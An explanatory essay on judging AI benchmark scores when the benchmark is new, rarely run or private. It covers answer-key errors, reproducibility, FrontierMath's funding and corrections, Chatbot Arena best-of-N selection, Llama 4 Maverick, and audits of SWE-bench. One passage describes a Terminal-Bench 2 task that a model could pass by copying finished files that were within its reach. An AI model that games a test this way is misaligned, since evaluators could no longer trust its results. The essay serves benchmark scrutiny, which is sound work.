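# How much weight to give AI benchmark results when the benchmark is new, rarely run or privately held

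## What a benchmark score claims, and what newness, few runs and secrecy hide

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to compare AI systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, journalists repeat them, and governments have begun to write benchmarks into law. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission review about 100 critical studies. They expect benchmarks to matter a good deal when regulators decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks" under the EU's AI Act.

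In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Many reported scores also come from tests that are a few months old, that only one or two parties have run, or that outsiders may not see. How much that matters depends on the steps between a test question and the reported score.

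### From one question to a headline

Suppose a company builds a benchmark of 200 questions, called items, about tenancy agreements. One item includes a one-page lease that begins on 1 March 2025, runs for twelve months, and requires the tenant to give notice at least two months before it ends. The model must give the last date on which she can do this. The answer key, the reference answer the scorer uses to mark the item right or wrong, is 28 December 2025. For programming items, the key is usually test code.

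The answer key for this item is questionable, and no later step can correct a wrong key. The lease ends on 28 February, so 28 December is two months earlier by the calendar, but notice on 31 December would still give the landlord all of January and February. A careful model that answers 31 December is marked wrong. One such item in 200 hardly matters, but twenty could lower a careful model's score by ten percentage points.

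The company then needs a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), which is the software that puts items to a model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. The harness has to give the model the whole lease and recognise a right answer. If it compares text character by character, it will mark "28/12/2025" wrong when the expected answer is "28 December 2025". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% of them scored answers at least partly by exact matching. A harness that checks only the date will also give full credit to a model that made two counting mistakes that cancelled out. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes the general point that a score provides no evidence about the parts of a piece of work that the scorer never examined.

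A run is one pass of a model through the benchmark's items at particular settings. It is evidence about a product only if the company tests the same model, at the same settings, that its customers will get. Different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. Scores also generally rise with more reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem. Even with random sampling turned off, answers vary a little from run to run.

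The model gets 164 of the 200 items right, a score of 82%. The company announces that its model can read tenancy agreements.

Several more steps separate the 82% from that claim. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, treats such steps as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on top of benchmark scores, uses four of them: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For the lease test they come to this:

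- Scoring: the 82% has to reflect correct answers, correctly marked.
- Generalisation: the model has to do about as well on other questions of the same kind that the company might have written.
- Extrapolation: it has to cope with a forty-page lease full of handwritten amendments.
- Decision: a housing charity that wants to let it advise tenants has to know what the wrong answers would cost them.

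The more general the claim, the more evidence it needs, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues from Kane's account. Claiming that a model can read tenancy agreements takes more evidence than claiming that it answers short questions about one-page leases.

A score can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. *The Price of Intelligence* uses ten anchors to fix its capability scale. When it dropped six questionable ones, the ranking of models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means an identical order), but the estimated rise in price with capability fell by half. The doubt about those six anchors therefore matters for a price index, but hardly at all for judging which model is stronger.

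Inferences that are each sound may also fail to support a conclusion when combined. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a case close to the invented one. Vendors of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (confident false statements) because the tools drew on retrieved documents. A later evaluation, with its method registered in advance, found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had evidence about how they built the tools but drew a conclusion about what the tools produced. The lease company could make the same mistake by combining two sound studies, one of the bare model on 200 short items and one of a finished product whose output a lawyer reviews. Both studies concern "legal work", but they test different things.

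### Repeatability, reproducibility and construct validity

Repeatability is agreement between runs by the same party with the same setup. Say the company runs its test three times and the model gets 164, 161 and 167 items right, or 82%, 80.5% and 83.5%. The scores differ by up to three points with nothing changed, so a single score of 83% for a rival model is not enough to conclude that the rival is better.

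Reproducibility is agreement between runs by different parties, each with its own setup. A university lab writes its own harness, tests the same model and gets 148 items right, or 74%. This differs from the headline figure by eight points, well outside the company's own spread. The two setups probably differ, and until somebody finds out how, neither score can be attributed to the model alone. The university's run is also independent, because the lab neither built the model nor depends on its developer for the result. A run by a contractor who relies on the developer to supply the figures would not be independent.

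*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) reports such a gap. It collects eight scores for one version of an essay-grading program, from the team that created it and four other teams that tried to repeat the work. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the scores ran from 0.680 to 0.732. Four of them came from conditions as close to identical as the teams could manage, yet still ranged from 0.680 to 0.726. In much of the field, a difference that large would pass for an impressive improvement. Belz takes the two definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, and compares the program to an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. The museum recorded the ring's weight as 92 grams in 1991 and 87.2 grams in 2012. Conservators had cleaned it in between, and without a record of the cleaning, the two weights would seem to contradict each other.

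The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, calls a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it partly with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it without them. A developer that reports its result was reproduced may therefore mean that someone else re-ran the developer's code.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. One way to check it for the lease benchmark is to remove the lease from every item and leave only the question. Suppose the model still gets 140 of 200 right, or 70%, because many items ask things like "may the tenant sublet without consent?" and the usual answer is no. The leases then added only 12 points to its 82% score. Most of that score reflects familiarity with standard terms, and it would do so even if every lab reproduced it exactly.

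Papers that introduce benchmarks often lack evidence on these points. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those papers had passed review at leading conferences, so readers have little reason to expect better evidence from a launch announcement.

### Three conditions that come apart

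People tend to run "new", "rarely run" and "private" together as one general reason for suspicion. They get in the way of different checks.

Errors in a new test have had little time to surface. People often discover wrong answer keys when a strong model fails an item and somebody reads its answer and finds that it was right. Someone would probably catch the lease item with two defensible dates this way eventually, but not in the test's first month.

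A rarely run test leaves few results to compare. A single score isn't enough to calculate repeatability or reproducibility, or to tell whether 82% is high for models of that generation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to check whether others have reported results on it, and often they will find few. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) counted 3,765 language and vision benchmarks with at least one result on Papers With Code, a public repository. Only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. The figures stop in 2022 and the repository was never complete, so they are only a rough guide to how thinly researchers spread their attention across benchmarks.

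A private benchmark is one whose owner withholds items or answers from the public, as with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. There are degrees of privacy. A held-out set consists of items, or only their answers, that the owner withholds from a party with access to the rest of the benchmark. A semi-private set consists of items that are hidden from the public but sent to model providers' servers whenever someone tests their models. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content (the items, keys and scoring rules) from its design (what the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the evidence that it does). An owner can keep the content private and still publish the design for outsiders to examine.

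| Condition | What it blocks | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| New | Finding the errors that surface only with use | Reading every item, if the owner has published them; running the test many times |
| Rarely run | Estimating chance variation; comparing results between parties | Reading every item, if public; auditing the key |
| Private | Reading items and keys; searching training data for them; running the test without the owner's consent | Many runs on many models by the owner; outside scrutiny of the design |

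A benchmark can be new, rarely run or privately held without being the other two. NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, for example, is private but much used. NIST keeps the test images secret, often even after an evaluation has ended. But any vendor may submit a program, and NIST repeats the evaluations periodically and publishes detailed results, so outsiders have plenty to compare.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, is the reverse case because anybody could read it and a great many people ran it. According to *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of mistakes on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a version that Vendrow and colleagues corrected in 2025. The faulty items had masked this difference, and they were still in the test after four years in which anybody could have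 audited it.

A benchmark can also be new, rarely run and privately held all at once. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data it withholds, published its first overview in July 2026 and is taking only a very limited number of outside models in its opening phase. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. That caution is right even though the programme is about as neutral as an evaluator gets, because neutrality doesn't make up for testing on a small number of tasks.

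### Why evaluators use such tests anyway

Old public tests have problems too, including contamination, which is a model's exposure to benchmark items or answers, in training or during the test, that can raise its score. Developers train models on text from the web, where public benchmarks are available. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions meant to match those in GSM8K. For some families of models, accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new questions.

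In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest score achieved and the differences between them are within the noise. They found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. A saturated benchmark cannot help anyone choose between leading models, even if it has been thoroughly checked.

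So an evaluator who wants a meaningful score in 2026 has good reason to write new items and keep them secret. Keeping its answers unpublished is the lease company's best defence against a model that has memorised them, but it also prevents a tenancy lawyer from pointing out the problem with 28 December.

However, secrecy protects a benchmark less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Truong and colleagues note that testing a commercial model over the internet means sending the test items to the provider, which could log them. Cruz and Aji observe that a developer can still try many versions on a closed test in private and disclose only the best result. In the data of Akhtar and colleagues, private test sets did little to prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question. Even a hidden test should become easy once models improve at the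 underlying task.

Researchers disagree about how much of a benchmark its owner should publish. It would be a mistake to mark a score down simply because the test is new or closed, since the model may have memorised a well-known test. A better guide is what the owner offers in place of open inspection, such as letting a second party see the items, repeating the runs or publishing the design. If the owner of a private test offers none of these, the reader has only the owner's word for the score.

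The checks start with who controls the test. They then cover whether its questions and answers are right, how much of the score is due to chance, whether the model was exposed to the test beforehand, whether others get the same result, and how outsiders can verify a test they aren't allowed to read. With those answers, a reader can decide whether the benchmark counts as established and how much weight to give its score as support for a particular claim.

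## Finding out who owns, pays for and runs the test

Even an owner who keeps every item secret can say who has a stake in the result. That information seldom appears next to the score. It tends to be in acknowledgements, footnotes and funding pages, and sometimes only in a contract. A reader who goes looking should try to answer seven questions:

1. Who wrote the items, and did the writers know whom they were working for?
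2. Who paid? A funder that also sells models gains from a good score.
3. Who owns the items? The owner decides who else may have them, and so whether anyone can repeat the test.
4. Who can see the questions?
5. Who can see the answers? A developer that has them can mark its own models as often as it likes.
6. Who ran the model? This can change from one score to the next on the same benchmark.
7. Who can delay or stop publication, either of the score or of the answers to the other six questions?

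### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that more than 60 mathematicians had written for it. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, when earlier models had solved no more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public first learned of OpenAI's support for the benchmark that same day, from a footnote in a revised version of the FrontierMath paper.

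After contributors and researchers raised concerns, Epoch AI published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except that Epoch AI was finalising a held-out set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received before the o3 announcement.

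OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them, could see many of the answers, ran the model, and could decide when its role in the benchmark became public. None of this shows that the 25.2% score was wrong. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the figure until it had tested the model on the held-out set. Readers at the time had good reason to treat the score as a plausible claim from the developer that nobody else had confirmed.

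Ownership has its largest effect on replication. The university lab in the lease example could rerun the test with its own harness, but no university can do that with FrontierMath unless OpenAI agrees to share the problems. Other developers can ask Epoch AI to test their models, but they can't practise on the problems beforehand. OpenAI can try an unfinished model on most of FrontierMath at any time, so comparisons between its models and its rivals' are less even than they look, whoever runs the final test.

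OpenAI promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described this as a verbal agreement, so outsiders can't read it and don't know what counts as training under it. Suppose a developer never trains on a problem but uses the answers to compare two versions of a model, keeps the better one, and does this fifty times. The final model will suit the benchmark rather well. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That would rule out this kind of use as well as training, but only for those two models, and outsiders can't check the claim.

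The held-out set helps with part of the problem. Without the answers, OpenAI can't automatically mark its models on those 50 problems. It can still study what kinds of problem they are, and it could hire mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the questions too gives better protection, and Epoch AI later did this for part of Tier 4, the hardest level of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had when it released that model:

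| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | OpenAI had the problem and solution | OpenAI had the problem only | OpenAI had neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

These counts date from before Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026. The 20 problems in the last column came closest to a fair test of an OpenAI model, although Epoch AI still had to send them to OpenAI's servers to run the test. With only 20 problems, each one is worth five percentage points. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on held-out and other problems did not differ by a statistically significant amount on either part of the benchmark.

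### Why Epoch AI took the money

Epoch AI admits that it handled the disclosure badly. Besiroglu said it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start, above all with the mathematicians. The contract stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public. By its own account, Epoch AI could still have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them never heard this.

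Epoch AI took OpenAI's money for FrontierMath because of the benchmark's cost. It had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI supplied both money and technical expertise. Epoch AI also argues that working with industry sponsors gives a benchmark more influence. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, most of the organisation's income comes from grants and donations. Before taking on a partner, it asks, among other things, whether the work will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence. It tries to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that donors don't subsidise AI companies. It has also committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and agreements on access to data. The original FrontierMath contract would not have met that commitment.

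OpenAI has remained a client of Epoch AI, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for work on a related set of unsolved problems. Epoch AI also lists contracts with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says that part of its savings is in semiconductor and AI stocks. Having several rival clients gives it less reason to favour any one of them, but perhaps just as much reason to stay on good terms with the industry. It publishes the size of its larger grants but not of its company contracts, so readers can't work out how much income it would lose if OpenAI left.

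An Epoch AI run of an OpenAI model is still independent, because Epoch AI didn't build the model and can produce and publish the score without OpenAI's approval. It deserves more trust than OpenAI's own run on the same problems, but somewhat less than a run by a group that takes no money from OpenAI and can show the problems to others.

### Publishing only the best result

Even a developer that has no say over a test can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

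The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website LMArena runs. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating competitors' strength from paired contests. The ratings work much like chess ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

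*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests. It also sampled contests on the site between January and March 2025 and counted the models competing under aliases before release. Meta had 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

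If all 27 versions are equally good, their measured scores will still differ by luck, because each score depends partly on which voters and prompts were involved. If the luck follows a normal distribution, any one version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or a little under one half. On average, the highest-scoring version scores 2.0 standard deviations above the true level that all 27 share.

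The number of points this is worth depends on the standard deviation. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, and their scores had margins of error of about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The invented lease benchmark had three runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The table gives the expected gain from luck alone in both cases.

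| Equally good versions tested | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Arena, at 11 points each | Lease test, at 1.5 percentage points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 3.4 |

The lease company could thus announce 85% instead of 82% without improving its model at all.

Singh and colleagues claim larger gains than these for the arena. In their simulations, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points and testing 20 adds about 50. Those figures are hard to reconcile, since testing more versions should produce a larger gain. By the same arithmetic, the 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the 50-point gain about 27. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure comes from a spread that the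 researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.

LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. A spread of 65 points makes sense only if voters really do like some versions more than others, and in that case most of the gain from picking the best one is real. LMArena makes this point too, saying that the arena helps developers find their best model and that it sees nothing wrong with that.

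But a small gain in score can raise a model's rank by several places. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, had performed about equally well in internal tests but scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replies that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it also means that a developer with 27 attempts can keep testing until a version scores high by chance, then announce its rank without mentioning the margin of error.

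LMArena also points out that the bias fades as visitors keep voting after a model's release, but this takes a while. If the site pools old and new votes, and luck inflated a model's score over its first 2,000 votes, about half of that inflation remains after 2,000 more. LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until they had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A fixed benchmark gets no new votes, so a lucky score in an announcement stays uncorrected until somebody runs the test again.

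Both parties have an interest in the dispute. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and enters its models in the arena. They disclose this and say they began the study because the site seemed to be showing their model to voters less often than other models. LMArena denies giving large companies special treatment. It says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025. Singh and colleagues count four Cohere versions on the main leaderboard and say they entered them for their experiments.

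The researchers and LMArena also disagree about access to the questions. Prompts from the arena's visitors pass through the developers' servers, so a company whose models appear often collects more of them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, against 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) combined. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is good evidence that training on arena data helps with prompts like ArenaHard's, but it doesn't measure how large the advantage is on the arena itself.

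Singh and colleagues want the site to publish the score of every version that a developer enters, and to limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Readers could then do the calculation above themselves. If the site doesn't publish every score, readers can check whether the developer says how many versions it tested and whether it chose the one to publish before or after seeing the scores. If the developer doesn't say, a lead of one or two standard deviations is weak evidence that its model is better.

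### Llama 4 Maverick

A company that chooses among versions can also end up advertising a score for a model that nobody outside the company can use. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on the arena, enough for second place. The post attributes that score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was different from the version people could download.

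Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's existing rules, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and promised to change its policies. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena added the released version to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

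The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal, and that some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older and less prominent ones. The experimental version dropped only to fifth when the arena corrected for length and formatting, so style explains part of its success, but probably not all of it. This hardly matters to a customer. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that received it.

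The published contests suggest that Maverick's second place came more from deliberate tuning than from luck. Singh and colleagues could count the 27 private versions but couldn't see their final scores, so the count doesn't show that Maverick was just the luckiest of them.

Meta's spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a more serious charge, that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality users were noticing on early technical problems at the services hosting the models.

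Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter when he left the company. He told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, since a company can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions. But LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving on poor terms with Meta's new AI leadership. Meta's own launch post supports his claim about the arena, but only his word supports his claim about other benchmarks.

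## Checking that the questions and answer keys are correct

An honest developer that tests the right model will still report a misleading score if the test contains errors. If 20 of the 200 items in the lease benchmark have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that scores 94%, or 188 items, is no better than the perfect model, because it must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least eight of the 20. It may have made the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, which is easy with a question like the one about 28 December, or it may have learned the wrong answers from a leaked copy.

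Wrong answer keys do the most harm when people compare strong models. The table's figures hold if the 20 bad items are no harder than the rest and no model matches a wrong key by accident.

| True accuracy | Score | Items marked wrong | Share of those with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 110 | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 56 | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 38 | 53% |
| 100% | 90% | 20 | 100% |

A weak model makes so many real mistakes that flawed questions and answer keys hardly matter. Once a model is right 90% of the time, more than half of its apparent failures come from errors in the benchmark. Scores then seem to level off just below the maximum, and people may mistake this for a limit of the models.

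Vague questions lower a good model's score less than wrong answer keys do. If 20 items each have two equally defensible readings, a perfect model will pick the intended one about half the time and lose about five points, and its score will vary more between runs. A test that is too strict has the same effect as a wrong key, because it rejects good answers.

A test that is too lax raises the score. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, by the blogger jonathanpgabor, gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2, where models carry out tasks by typing commands. One task asks the model to find lost changes to a website in the project's history and merge them back in. Copies of the finished files were in a folder the model could read, and the tests checked only the contents of the files, so a model could pass by copying them across.

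*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts failures into model errors, grader errors (like marking "28/12/2025" wrong in the lease test) and benchmark errors (a defective question or reference solution). A missing assumption counts as a benchmark error only if the solver needs it and can't work it out from the question.

Grader errors are the easiest to fix because saved answers can be re-marked. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* benchmark. One had a grader error, so Epoch AI re-marked the saved answers, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each gained one correct answer. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI had to rerun it on every model that had scored above 10%. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. The private set had 48 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

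### FrontierMath's error rate

Those two repairs turned out to be a small part of the problem. Epoch AI's estimates of how many FrontierMath problems were faulty rose steeply over 19 months:

| Date | What Epoch AI reported | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Errors needing correction, from second reviews of a random subsample | about 5% |
| October 2025 | Known errors not yet corrected | 2% |
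| October 2025 | Cautious allowance for all errors | 10% |
| May 2026 | Fatal errors flagged by an AI-assisted review | about a third |
| June 2026 | Errors corrected, or problems removed | 42% |

The first figure, an error rate of about 1 in 20, comes from the launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). The announcement reports that expert mathematicians checked every problem for correctness and ambiguity, and that Epoch AI then had a random subsample reviewed again, which produced this rate. It describes the rate as comparable to that of other major benchmarks.

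The May figure is from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, which also said that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and would publish corrected scores after a thorough human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes of 12 June: 123 corrections and five removals in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrections and seven removals in Tier 4. The total, 147 of the original 350 problems, is higher than the May figure, even though the human review could have ruled out false alarms. This may be because the AI-assisted review was still under way in May.

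Bad luck in the 2024 sample is very unlikely to explain the gap. If 42% of the problems were already faulty, the chance of finding at most one in a random sample of 20 is about 1 in 3,500, and it is even smaller for larger samples. The problems added later probably weren't much worse either. If only 5% of the 180 problems in a November 2024 version were faulty, about four-fifths of those added later would have to be faulty to reach 42% overall. More likely, the second reviewers looked at faulty problems and passed them.

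A FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Reading through the author's solution is far less work, but it makes a reviewer more likely to repeat the author's mistakes. Few people are qualified even to check a solution this way. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said the problems he looked at were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them. Epoch AI called the errors in FrontierMath "small but critical", the sort an expert can miss in an otherwise sound argument.

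The models of 2024 couldn't help find errors in the answer key either. They solved so few of the problems that an answer that differed from the key was almost no evidence that the key was wrong. Once models could solve a good share of the benchmark, a different answer became a reason to recheck the key.

Epoch AI's notice doesn't describe how the AI-assisted review worked, but *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a careful AI audit of medical exam questions. The researchers gave an AI model 612 questions, including 107 that all twelve tested models had missed and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had solved. They didn't tell it which group a question belonged to or show it the twelve models' answers. It answered each question before judging the published key. A second reviewer was instructed to defend the key against every objection, and an objection stood only if this reviewer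 conceded. That happened for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed and for none of the 60 that all twelve had solved.

Removing the 125 questions with standing objections raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. FrontierMath showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version are higher across the board and rankings are similar. Most of the faults must therefore have caused right answers to be marked wrong, and must have affected all the leading models alike.

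It is hard to say how much the corrections raised scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it, using figures from different outlets. On the 48 private problems in the old version, 35.4% is 17 problems. If GPT-5.5 still solved those 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 remaining private problems, or 71%. The corrections could therefore account for nearly all of the rise, but only if GPT-5.5 had failed every one of the 12 problems before they were corrected and solved them all afterward. Some of the rise probably came from running the model again or from different settings.

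The correction matters little for judging which model was ahead on FrontierMath, but it weakens claims about what models could not do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, allowed for errors in 10% of problems and concluded that another 20% were likely out of reach for the models of the time. If the allowance is 42%, the same subtraction leaves no problems out of reach.

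Outsiders can read only 12 of the problems, so they have to trust Epoch AI on the corrections, as they did on the original keys. Epoch AI is more credible for having published a figure so much worse than its first one, since an owner that reports no errors may not have looked for any.

### Two public coding tests

Anyone can read the questions and tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark made up of 500 real faults in open-source Python software. The model gets users' description of a fault and the code from before it was repaired, and has to write its own repair. The benchmark's software then runs the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their repair. OpenAI chose the 500 faults in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software engineers had independently checked each one.

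In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every objection. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the problems.

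One problem requires a program to read type hints in Python code. The tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the problem description, so a model that writes a working repair fails if it calls its function something else. In another problem, the original programmer had fixed three faults together and written tests for all three, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

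The Decoder mistakenly reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Faulty problems tend to be overrepresented in such a group, consistent with the table at the start of this section. 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

That is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 problems. Few of those can have tests that reject good repairs, since o3 passed them so reliably. But they could still have tests that accept bad repairs, because a model is more likely to pass a problem every time if its test is lax.

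Even 16% is more than Epoch AI had estimated. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) put the error rate at 5–10% and called it relatively low. Brand and Denain examined by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. Also applying it to problems that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

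Brand and Denain sampled sensibly, and they say they judged strictly in order to get an upper limit. But they assumed that a problem was sound if three of the five systems had solved it. A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original repair, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. Brand and Denain were also reassured that the projects' maintainers had accepted every repair. But the maintainers were judging whether the repair worked, and had no reason to ask whether its tests would be fair to somebody who solved the problem differently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the 5–10% estimate.

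OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but within months it had audited that one too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

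OpenAI also reports that the two reviews overlapped in 74% of cases. This figure concerns the type of fault, not whether a task was broken at all. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. Both percentages exclude any faults among the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task's description specifies a single space, but its hidden test requires two. Even this small mismatch causes a model that follows the instructions to fail. But the engineers thought that lax tests, which raise scores, were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

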